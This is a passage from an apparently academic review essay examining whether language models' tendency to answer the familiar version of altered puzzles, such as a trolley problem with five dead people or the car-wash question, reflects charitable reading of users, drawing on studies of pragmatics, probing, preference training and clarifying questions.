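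Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) give some evidence, in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, about which part of the skill is weak. They built programs in which a language model performs separate steps of interpretation, such as suggesting what a speaker might mean and judging which maxim the speaker has broken. The models were good at suggesting possible meanings, but they were worse at judgments that required a theoretical measure than at intuitive ones. Noisy-channel inference requires both suggesting meanings and making judgments. Judging how likely a user was to type "dead" by accident is much harder than thinking of the possibility that the user meant the familiar trolley problem, which is easy.

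### Whether models expect speakers to say surprising things

The relevance objection holds that a cooperative reader takes an unexpected detail to be there for a reason. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested a closely related skill. Suppose you read that Mary is a surprising person and then that she was digging a hole with a fork. Earlier experiments found that people tend to read this more easily than the same passage with "shovel", because they were expecting something worth mentioning. People show a similar effect in text-message conversations, where the only sign of a surprise is that somebody bothered to send the message.

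The researchers first measured the probability that nine models assigned to each word. Describing Mary as surprising raised the probability of "fork", but "shovel" generally remained more likely. As Liu and colleagues point out, this is partly unavoidable. There are many odd things to dig with, so no single one has to become more probable than a shovel, even for a reader who expects something odd.

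They then had GPT-5 and two Qwen models reason before rating how expected each word was from 0 to 100. These models did rate the odd object as more expected when the text called Mary surprising, but not in the text-message conversations. Summaries of their reasoning show that this was because, in 56% of those cases, the models either found no cue in the conversation or thought it pointed towards something ordinary.

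An altered dilemma resembles the text messages, because the only sign that "dead" matters is that the user wrote it. A reader who doesn't expect people to say odd things on purpose will be too quick to suspect a slip, or may pass over the detail entirely. But the comparison with people is loose, because the human experiments measured reading times and the models gave ratings.

### The car-wash question

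The car-wash question is the reverse of an altered dilemma. Defenders of substitution say that the model looked past the user's words to the user's purpose. In the car-wash question, the user states the purpose, which is to wash a car, and many models missed what it required.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this with seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They worded the question in six ways, with the car wash 100 meters away, and six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" on every wording. They also asked about filling the tank at a gas station and replacing a flat tire at a tire shop. Across all three errands, those six models got nine of 108 prompts right.

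The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and asked the same models about going to a coffee shop. The sensible answer for coffee changes from walking to driving as the distance grows, while for the car wash it is always to drive. Yet in every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as for coffee. Changing the destination from a coffee shop to a car wash moved each model towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In the six failing models, that wasn't enough to outweigh the short distance, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 meters and three kilometers.

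The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at every distance. Its preference also varied with distance, but it barely favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small push towards driving was enough for it to choose driving.

### Whether asking implies that walking is possible

Some commenters defended the answer "walk" by arguing that a sincere question suggests walking is possible, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash.

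The distance experiment doesn't refute this. If the car is already at the car wash, distance should matter just as it does for a trip to the coffee shop. A reader unsure where the car was might also lean somewhat towards driving, as the models did.

Other controls are more useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a tiny edit removes a hidden obstacle. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" gives the user an object they can carry. If models took every question as a sign that both options were possible, they should have recommended the easy option for the couch too, but they usually didn't. On average, ten models chose the more demanding action 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, and at least 92% of the time for other obstacles.

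So models don't generally infer from a question that the easy option will work. A defender could fairly answer that cars are a special case, since a car may already be at the car wash but a couch can't have become lighter. The best way to test this is to tell the model where the car is.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude never recommended driving in 20 attempts with the plain question. When the prompt included the car's model, location and parking status, Claude recommended driving 30% of the time. If it had only been assuming that the car was at the car wash, it should have done much better with this information. It recommended driving 85% of the time when the prompt instead had it set out the situation and the task before answering, which suggests that it had lost track of the goal.

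The content of the replies also fits badly with the idea that the car was already at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two replies that recommend walking, from Gemini and DeepSeek. One objects that driving such a short distance is inefficient, and the other says the only reason to drive would be something like trouble walking. Like the reply that IBM quoted, both assume that the user has a car at home.

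### Checking for a habit of saying "drive"

Jo's 85% doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood the goal. A prompt that pushed the model towards driving on every question would raise the score just as well. To rule this out, Li, Zhang and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model chooses the demanding action when there is no obstacle from the rate at which it does so when there is one:

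selectivity = P(demanding action | obstacle) − P(demanding action | no obstacle)

A model that always said "drive" would score zero. These are some of their results on the 100 pairs:

| | Demanding action, obstacle present | Demanding action, obstacle removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
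| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The strongest model did about as well as people, so at least one current model can take account of an unstated requirement. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised every obstacle but also inferred some that weren't there. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time in scenarios where an object had to be at the destination.

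The researchers tried three prompts on each of four models, including one that told the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by four points. Three of the four models already identified nearly every obstacle, which left little room for the kind of improvement Jo reported. Still, the result is a reason not to treat more "drive" answers as proof of better understanding.

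### What probes found inside two models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied two open models in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a prompt contained a hidden obstacle. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. But its output correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favored the correct action (0.13 and 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match).

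They also copied part of the internal activity from a prompt that stated the obstacle outright into the model's processing of a prompt that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 590 on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect.

The paper concludes that the models have the information but often fail to use it, but the evidence leaves room for doubt. The probe could have learned some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or style. The scenarios came from HOB, an earlier collection by the same group, and when Li, Zhang and colleagues audited 100 of its pairs, only four differed by a minimal edit. The prompts in the probe study may have had the same flaw. The copied activity also came from a prompt that stated the obstacle, so copying it may have supplied the missing fact to Qwen3-14B, and the result doesn't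 prove that the model already had it.

If the conclusion is right, a model could represent the five people as dead and still compare five lives with one, without having classified "dead" as a mistake. Researchers could check for that classification by training a probe on ordinary sentences with and without typos, then applying it to altered dilemmas that the model gets wrong.

### Correcting a speaker's slip

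The most direct test of the defence is whether models repair sentences as people do. The best positive evidence is still Cai and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT, like people, assumed a missing "to" more readily than an extra one. ChatGPT gave the sensible reading 92% of the time when a "to" seemed to be missing and 74% of the time across both types of absurd sentence, which implies about 56% when there seemed to be an extra "to". It was also more likely overall to assume a slip than the people in Gibson's experiments were.

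ChatGPT in 2023 therefore had something like the skill the defence needs. But more than half the time it assumed slips that were unlikely, so its judgment looks poor even if its repairs were genuine.

Emura and Sugawara tested newer models but excluded the most relevant sentences. They dropped any sentence type that a model understood less than 80% of the time when it had no other task. For all seven models, this removed the type that seems to be missing a "to". The models may have scored low because they were repairing these sentences, in which case the filter discarded the evidence, or because they found them confusing.

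Emura and Sugawara's results also suggest that apparent repairs may come from a tendency to say yes. When three models had to do arithmetic as well, they made more mistakes on questions whose right answer was no. If a model with this tendency reads that the cocktail blended the bartender and is asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail, it will appear to have repaired the sentence. People have this tendency too. In a small comparison, the 14 people whose data were kept did slightly worse on absurd sentences than on sensible ones. The gap grew from 2.5 percentage points to 6.4 when they also had to do arithmetic, but the group was too small for a statistical test.

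Nobody seems to have repeated Gibson's other tests on current models, such as surrounding a sentence with more errors to see if the model assumes more slips. Those tests would show whether a model adjusts to the writer, which comparing a missing "to" with an extra one can't show.

### False assumptions and impossible requests

A question can also contain a mistake that doesn't affect its answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", though the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3 gave the answer that ignores the error, in this case Antoni Gaudí, to questions like this 72% of the time. As with the Moses illusion in people, this could be charity or carelessness. Someone who asks the question probably does want the architect's name, but a better answer would also correct the city.

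Accepting other false assumptions is harder to excuse. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied how strongly a question took a claim for granted. Qwen3 8B's factual accuracy fell from 75% at the weakest level to 37% at the strongest without reasoning, and from 80% to 55% with it. The facts don't change with the wording of the question, even if a cooperative listener might trust a confident speaker a little more. The models relied too heavily on the user's words, which is the opposite of the error a model makes when it ignores "dead".

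Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, rejecting the impossible plan in 55% of cases, while eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the failure rates on this set are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

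In many cases, the model noticed the problem and went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all its responses. A charitable reader who noticed the slotted spoon's holes might assume the user meant a ladle and answer on that basis, or might point them out. A plan that still uses the slotted spoon does neither. A remark about the odd word is therefore not enough to show that the model interpreted the question.

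### Having the skill and using it

Wu and colleagues returned to the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied. When they asked about the underlying fact without the original task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this kind of failure a "semantic illusion", in which a model answers wrongly although it can answer an equivalent question correctly without further training.

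Many substitutions probably fit that definition. A model that says to pull the lever in the dead-people trolley problem may well say no if asked plainly whether to kill a person to protect five corpses. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability altogether, and points out that people fall for the Moses illusion too. The warning is sound, so a bad answer to one trolley problem can't show that a model is unable to interpret speakers.

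But the same gap between having an ability and using it counts against the defence. A model's success with Juan's party or the missing "to" doesn't show how it arrived at its advice about the lever.

A follow-up to Jo's experiment shows how easily a model can fail to use an ability it has. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set out the situation and the task before answering the car-wash question. With that instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the same instruction was inside longer prompts of the kind that companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with another. The user's question and what the user wanted were the same each time.

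## Whether helpfulness training rewards answering the familiar question

If someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an "age", the helpful reply gives the time for an egg. A rater would almost certainly prefer it to a reply explaining that ages can't be boiled. Models might learn to read charitably because people reward them for answering the question a user meant to ask, and then read altered dilemmas the same way.

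The explanation has five steps:

1. Some of the prompts that developers use in training contain slips.
2. Raters spot a slip and work out what the user wanted.
3. They rank a reply to the intended question above a reply to the literal one.
4. Training moves the model towards the kind of reply that raters prefer.
5. The model then repairs prompts that contain no slip, including altered dilemmas.

The first four steps are plausible, and OpenAI has published material that supports parts of them. But only the fifth step would explain substitution, and the evidence for it is indirect.

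### What OpenAI asked its raters to prefer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, which could only continue text, to follow instructions, and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample replies and ranked models' replies to about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The researchers then trained InstructGPT to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

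The paper's excerpt from the contractors' guidelines gives "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of helpful behavior. This is close to a premise of the charitable-reading defence.

However, the excerpt comes from the final evaluation, when contractors judged the finished models, and the guidelines had changed during the project. During training, contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers asked them to infer what each user intended. The contractors probably rewarded some repairs, but we can't tell whether they had read that sentence by then.

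Other guidelines in the excerpt favor the altered question. Replies should not assume context beyond what the user has provided and should correct false assumptions. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the reply should point out that she didn't. A contractor who followed these guidelines might well mark down a reply to the dead-people trolley problem that treated the five as alive.

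Contractors may never have seen an altered moral dilemma. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 7.9% were labelled ambiguous and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. If those shares held for the whole set, it contained about 2,600 ambiguous prompts and 365 moral ones, and an ambiguous prompt need not contain a mistake. Contractors also skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, which excluded some of the cases where a model most needs to learn to ask for clarification.

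The raters could also have made the same mistake as the models. As in the Moses illusion, a contractor in a hurry might miss "dead" and rank a polished discussion of the ordinary trolley problem first. Training would then reward answering the familiar question even though nobody had inferred that the prompt contained a slip. Only one contractor ranked the replies to most prompts, so a second reader would rarely have caught the error.

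### How a preference could become a habit

The reward model gives each reply a score, r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 100 training prompts each contain an odd word, which is a slip in 90 of them and deliberate in the other 10 (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that the raters judge every case correctly. If the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it will give the higher score to the reply that treats the word as a slip in the 90 cases, and to the reply that takes it literally in the other 10.

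If the reward model can't tell the ten deliberately altered prompts from the other 90, its best prediction is that the repaired reply will win 90% of the time. It will then score that reply about 2.2 points higher on all 100 prompts. A language model trained on these scores would learn to repair the ten deliberate prompts too, even though the raters preferred the literal reply for all ten.

The same raters could therefore teach a model either to judge whether an odd detail in a prompt is a mistake or to correct every odd detail. Which one it learns depends partly on whether the training prompts include enough intentionally odd details for the two habits to be rated differently overall.

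InstructGPT may have picked up a different habit in this way. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and the model then sometimes hedged on questions with clear answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned the contractors' preference for hedging, but they didn't test this.

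Hedging could also look like substitution. A chatbot might say that the dead-people trolley problem has no universally correct answer because it is discussing the ordinary version, or because it has learned to say this about moral questions in general. To tell the difference, we would have to check whether the rest of the reply treats the five people as alive.

Another of InstructGPT's mistakes suggests that it had not learned to repair every odd question. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it took the question at face value and offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. This is only weak evidence against a habit of repair, because it isn't clear what sensible question the user could have meant. The researchers suspect that the model went along with false assumptions because few training prompts contained any. Altered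 dilemmas were presumably even rarer, so this stage of training may have done little to change how the model handled them.

### What developers' published rules ask for

Developers now publish much fuller accounts of how they want models to interpret users. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a model should consider "the underlying intent and context" of an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works on either reading or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate.

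OpenAI also says that when users make mistakes, such as forgetting a "not" or giving contradictory details that suggest a faulty memory, the model should lean towards checking with them before it takes any action that could have bad consequences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar balance for models that act on a user's behalf, which have to fill in missing details while controlling real-world side effects.

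These rules fit flagged correction much better than silent correction, since a model that silently replaces "dead" has not stated its assumption. But other parts of the *Model Spec* are more favorable to silent correction. An instruction that the model suspects is mistaken does not apply, and the model should typically ignore it. This rule may not cover the word "dead", which is a fact in a question and not an instruction. OpenAI also wants models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want.

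In one of the examples, OpenAI even approves of a reply based on an unstated guess about the user. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the preferred reply avoids a plain no because the user may be a parent with a child listening.

None of this shows how models behave. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it "a north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Even if that is right in general, it doesn't show that the document caused any particular answer to a trolley problem.

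The dates also limit what these rules can explain. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified its guidance on mistaken instructions in September 2025 and its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026. GPT-4o and o1, which produced many of the known failures on altered puzzles, came out before either change.

### What fine-tuning does to implicature

There is better evidence that later training can improve a model's grasp of what speakers imply. Ruis and colleagues compared four groups of models on the test where Juan answers a party invitation with "I have to work". One group had learned only to predict text. The other three had further training on conversations, on sets of tasks with one instruction per set, or on tasks where every example had its own instruction. The table shows some of the accuracies. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 86%.

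| Further training | Model | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| None | Cohere's base model | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per set of tasks | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per example | Cohere's command model | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per example | OpenAI's text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |
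| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Training on conversations alone didn't help, which is surprising because the test was about conversation. The models that did best were trained to follow a wide variety of instructions.

The two Cohere models are the cleanest comparison, because Cohere made the command model by further training the base model. With five worked examples, the command model was about ten percentage points more accurate than the base model. Without examples the difference was under two points, possibly because the command model had trouble with the yes-or-no format. Its accuracy didn't fall when the examples had random labels, so it seems to have learned the format from them and not how to interpret the replies.

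Model size also mattered. The smallest model in the same OpenAI series as text-davinci-001 scored 56.5% without examples, no better than models trained only to predict text.

The companies kept their training methods secret, so Ruis and colleagues couldn't run a controlled experiment, but they are fairly confident that the individual instructions made the difference. If so, training a model to be helpful can improve the kind of skill the defence relies on. But they grouped the models by the form of their instructions, so the results don't show what preference training adds. Also, a model can understand Juan without doubting that he meant what he said.

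Cai and colleagues' experiment with the candle sentences comes closer to testing repair. ChatGPT often assumed a slip even when one was unlikely, as we might expect if raters had rewarded its repairs too generously. But the experiment didn't test ChatGPT at an earlier stage of training, so we can't tell which part of its training was responsible.

### Answering instead of asking

A model that suspects a mistake could ask the user about it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied how often models build shared understanding the way people do in conversation, by asking what someone meant or confirming that they have understood. When models took turns in existing dialogues, they did this less than people and tended to write as if the shared understanding were already there. Training on the preference data of the time made them do it even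 less.

Raters may unintentionally encourage models to answer the familiar question. Suppose a user poses the trolley problem with five dead people on the track. One reply asks, "Are the five people already dead?" and another gives four well-organized paragraphs of moral philosophy. A rater who sees only these replies may prefer the second because it gives an answer, while the clarifying question is useful only once the user has replied.

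*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) tests a remedy, preference labels that take account of the next turn in the conversation. On question-answering tasks, training with these labels worked better than training with the usual ones. It could also teach models to decide when a clarifying question was worth asking. The tendency to answer without asking therefore seems to depend on how developers collect preferences, which they can change.

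This evidence helps explain why models make silent corrections, but not why they choose the familiar version. A model that never asks questions could just as easily assume that the user meant "dead" and advise leaving the lever alone.

### Prediction and reasoning as rival causes

Training on prediction is an obvious candidate for the cause, because it could make a model favor the standard discussion of the trolley problem before any rater has seen a reply. It can also cause errors that no rater would have rewarded as repairs to the question, such as GPT-4's miscounted letters. Preference training might strengthen the tendency to give the standard answer if raters miss the changed word and like the fluent reply, or weaken it if they notice the word and mark the reply down.

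Reasoning training might also lead models to answer the familiar question. Developers often use mathematics problems for this training. These problems need definite answers, and most probably have nothing wrong with them. A model could learn from this that a problem with an odd condition or a trivial solution must contain a mistake. This might explain why the model given "permanently infertile" rabbits decided they were only temporarily infertile. The reward at this stage comes from the final answer, so a model could learn to read problems this way even if no human rater preferred that reading.

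In ReasoningTrap, several models did worse on altered puzzles with extended reasoning switched on. This shows that a habit learned from raters can't fully explain these models' failures, since their preference training was the same in both settings. A defender of that explanation could reply that extended reasoning gives the habit more chances to affect the answer, for instance because the model has more time to consider whether the alteration is a typo. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because both settings use the same fully trained model.

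### Whether a rewarded habit would be charitable

If preference training turns out to cause substitution, a defender could say that models answer the familiar version because people taught them to look for the intended question. That would be a good explanation of the behavior, but it wouldn't be enough to make each answer a charitable reading.

Designers added autocorrect to phones because it usually gives people the word they wanted. If your phone keeps changing a friend's unusual surname into a common word, however often you change it back, you wouldn't say it had made a reasonable inference about what you meant. A phone that stopped after the second time would at least be responding to evidence about you.

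A model could interpret users by an intuition it learned in training, but a reading based on what the user probably meant has to change when the evidence about the user changes. If a model corrects "dead" as readily as "van", and keeps doing so after the user has said the wording is deliberate, it is not inferring what the user meant, even if the habit began with thousands of sensible judgments by raters.

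By this test, the existing results are mixed but mostly count against the defence. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still did badly on altered items when told that the wording was correct, but GPT-4.5 improved a lot on unsolvable problems after seeing an example of one.

If far more users make slips than write trick questions, a model that always corrects apparent slips may serve people better on average than one that never does. That could justify a developer's choice between those two models if they were the only options. It wouldn't justify the answer to the dead-people trolley problem if the developer could have trained a model to tell likely slips from unlikely ones, or to mention its guess about what the user meant.

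### Comparing one model at every stage

To find out which training stage leads a model to answer the familiar question, researchers could give it the same altered dilemmas after each stage. This is practical with some open models, which come with saved copies from several stages. The dilemmas should include changes that look like slips, such as "van", and changes that don't, such as "dead".

A model that has only learned to predict text may not answer questions properly, so a fair comparison needs a method that works for every copy. Researchers could measure the probability each copy gives to two fixed endings, pulling the lever and leaving it alone, much as Ruis and colleagues did with "yes" and "no". They should also do this for the ordinary dilemma, since a copy might favor one ending whatever the facts. If adding "dead" makes almost no difference to the probabilities, the copy is treating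 the two dilemmas alike.

The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause of substitution | When it should appear | Which changes it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | Already present after training on prediction | Both kinds, though small changes are easier to overlook |
| A rewarded habit of repair | Rises after preference training | Both kinds |
| A learned ability to judge slips | Rises after preference training | Mainly those that look like slips |
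| Reasoning training | Rises after reasoning training | Mainly those that make the question odd or too easy |

Suppose a model answers the familiar version 40% of the time for both kinds of change before preference training. If the figure rises to 70% for both, the model has probably learned to repair indiscriminately. If it rises to 70% for "van" and falls to 10% for "dead", the model has learned something much closer to charitable reading. The researchers should also repeat the test with a note that the wording is deliberate. This would be most informative for the later copies, because they have learned to follow instructions.

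Even a clear rise in familiar answers after preference training wouldn't prove that raters had rewarded repairs, because that stage also changes many other things, including how much a model hedges. To test the raters' influence directly, researchers could give two copies of one instruction-tuned model the same preference training, but remove every prompt containing a slip from the second copy's data. If both copies then answered the familiar version equally often, rewards for repair would not be the cause. A third copy could train on all the original data plus rankings for deliberately odd prompts, where raters had preferred the literal reply. If it learned to take "dead" literally while still correcting "trolely", developers could keep the useful repairs without teaching models to ignore what users write on purpose.

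## How to answer and score a question whose intended reading is unclear

Suppose a user sends the footbridge version of the trolley problem with "a large van" in place of "a large man", and nothing else in the prompt shows whether the change was deliberate. A model could make a silent correction and discuss pushing the man. It could answer literally and say to push the van. It could make a flagged correction, discussing the man but mentioning that it read "van" as "man". Or it could ask which one the user meant before answering.

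The best choice depends on how likely each reading is and how much a wrong guess would cost. In this example, all the numbers are invented. Say there is a 30% chance that the writer meant the altered version. Answering the version the writer didn't mean costs 10, and adding a flag costs 1, because the user has an extra sentence to read. The expected costs are:

- silent correction: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- literal answer: 0.7 × 10 = 7
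- flagged correction: 1

Flagging has the lowest expected loss, even though silent correction would be right 70% of the time. This assumes that a user who sees the flag can easily get the other answer. If they had to write back, at a loss of 2, the expected loss from flagging would be 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6, still the lowest.

A clarifying question might carry a penalty of 2 every time, since the user gets nothing useful until they reply. It is therefore a poor choice in a discussion of ethics, but a better one when a model is about to do something it can't undo, because flagging the ambiguity doesn't help after the model has acted.

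### Why nobody minds a corrected typo

We can apply the same penalties to the slips discussed earlier, using the invented probabilities from the noisy-channel calculations and a guess of 0.1% for "trolely".

| Odd wording | Chance that the writer meant it | Silent correction | Literal answer | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trolely" | 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.99 | 1 |
| "a large van" | 34% | 3.4 | 6.6 | 1 |
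| "five dead people" | 98% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

It is best to correct the typo "trolely" silently, because only one word fits and flagging the correction would take far more of the user's time than it saved. A wrong correction would also be easy to fix, since the reply will contain the word "trolley" and a user who meant something else will notice at once.

When a moral fact has been changed, however, more than one reading makes sense. If the model doesn't say which one it chose, a wrong choice can reverse the advice without the user noticing.

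By these figures, a model can answer the dead-people version literally without comment. Flagging becomes worthwhile if the stakes rise. If somebody were going to act on the answer and a mistake meant a loss of 1,000, the 2% chance of a slip would make the expected loss 20, while the loss from flagging would still be 1.

### What people do when they are unsure

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that whether people ask for clarification depends on expected regret, meaning how much they stand to lose by acting on their best guess instead of knowing what the speaker wants. In the 30% example, the best unflagged guess is silent correction and its expected regret is 3, so finding out what the speaker wants would be worth a loss of up to 3.

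In one experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" People were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the customer's tastes were unclear and the bar had many drinks, but tended to list every drink when there were only a few. The dead-people trolley problem resembles the case with few drinks because it has two plausible readings, and one of them takes only a sentence to answer, so a model can answer both without asking which was meant.

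In the second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The rating for asking a question rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was a second cabinet, but adding a third made no further difference. Raising the stakes, for example from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about four points. People evidently respond to both doubt and stakes, though less precisely than if they followed the arithmetic above.

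Real questions are often harder to interpret than these. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) collects 500 exchanges from a Reddit forum in which the asker replied to an answer, usually to say that it missed the point. One asker wrote that phones can do much more than a TI-84 calculator and asked why the calculator was still "so huge". Somebody explained why schools make students use it, and the asker replied that they wanted to know why it was so bulky.

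That answerer made a sensible guess without flagging it, and the guess was wrong. The mistake did little harm because the answer was plainly about popularity, so the asker could correct it straight away. A discussion of whether to sacrifice one person for five looks like an answer to either version, so the reader can't spot a wrong guess as easily.

Srikanth and colleagues call a question poorly posed if answerers can't settle on a dominant interpretation even after thinking about what the asker wants. They measure this with entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same interpretation and highest when the choices are evenly spread. With two possible interpretations, the maximum is 1 bit. The probabilities in the table give about 0.9 bits for the "van" prompt, so by this measure it is nearly as unclear as a two-way question can be. The "dead" prompt is fairly clear, at about 0.1 bits.

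They also compared people's answers with those of 12 models from 2024 or earlier. For each question, two language models had listed possible interpretations. A person's answer covered 44% of them on average, and a model's covered 77%, even though the models were limited to five sentences. When people agreed on an interpretation, the models' answers often centered on a different one or were spread over several. Asked "Why can't I get drunk?", people mostly assumed the asker was drinking without getting drunk, while models brought up the legal drinking age and medications.

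Models that usually cover several readings of an unclear question might be expected to cover both readings of an altered dilemma if they had identified them. When they substitute the familiar version, they give only one, which somewhat weakens the charitable-reading defence. The comparison is loose, because most of the interpretations on Reddit were different aspects of a topic, not corrections of a slip. But if models often misjudge what people want to know, that is also a reason for them to state their guesses.

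### Recognizing that information is missing

Sometimes the problem is that the user has left out something that matters, rather than which reading they intended. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats recognizing such gaps as one of five moral skills. The other four are identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter and reaching a judgment. In the study, six models and members of the public answered questions about moral scenarios, and about 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

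On 12 scenarios from published research, judges preferred four of the six models over people for identifying further information that might be relevant. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. On these, only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a clear advantage at identifying missing information, and three models, including Gemini, were worse than people at picking out the features that mattered.

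So a model can be good at asking for more facts while overlooking the ones it already has. In the dead-people trolley problem, the decisive fact, that the five people are already dead, is in the prompt. A model that overlooked this and asked about their ages might still impress a judge who was looking for curiosity. The judges compared answers without checking whether the missing information would have changed the verdict, so the experiment can't distinguish useful questions from ones that only sound thoughtful.

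A good question can still help when a prompt is unclear. If a user writes "a large van", a model could ask whether anyone is inside. Sound advice about a van would depend on the answer, and the question would show the typo to a user who meant "a large man".

Kilov and colleagues also point out that a tidy scenario follows Grice's maxim of relevance, so readers assume that whatever it mentions matters. The dead-people prompt is very tidy, with no weather, no names and hardly any adjectives, so "dead" stands out to a reader who takes in the whole sentence. A model that misses the word there might do worse with a long, untidy message from a real user.

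### The price of flagging too often

Flagging would make a model's reply worse on every prompt where the doubt it raised was unnecessary, even though it seems to do almost no harm in the example. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) show how large this harm can be in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They tested methods for getting models to correct false assumptions in questions, and scored replies from 1 to 5. A reply got 5 for clearly identifying a false assumption, or for not attempting a correction when the question was sound.

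The methods that caught the most false assumptions tended to do worst on sound questions. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged individual assumptions from questions about cancer. Without outside sources, it recognized 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It accepted a larger share of true assumptions, 222 of 300, when they were simple encyclopedia facts.

Wang and colleagues then labelled 100 real questions that people had sent to chatbots, and found false assumptions in about 13%. They used this share to weight the two scores:

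overall score = 0.13 × score on questions with false assumptions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

Suppose one method scores 5 on questions with false assumptions and 2 on sound questions, and another scores 2 and 5 (these scores are invented). Under this weighting, the first gets 2.4 overall and the second gets 4.6. In the real results, simply asking the model the question scored best under the same weighting, and a method that looked for false assumptions before answering scored worst.

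The comparison with altered dilemmas has limits. Correcting a claim about cancer requires medical knowledge, whereas flagging "dead" only requires detecting that the prompt differs from a familiar story. The user also can't be wrong about the facts of an invented dilemma, because the prompt sets them. A model that learned to query every departure from a famous text would irritate people who write their own variations, and a test that rewards flags without penalizing needless ones would encourage this behavior.

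### What a single answer key hides

Most tests of altered puzzles compare each reply with one correct answer. For the dead-people trolley problem, that answer would be to leave the lever alone. A model would get zero if it took "dead" for a probable mistake and answered the ordinary version without saying so, or if it missed the word, so the score can't be used to distinguish charitable reading from carelessness.

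A model can also get full marks without reading the question carefully. It might leave the lever alone because the five people are already dead, but it might instead do so because it refuses to kill anyone in any trolley problem or because it has seen this prompt before.

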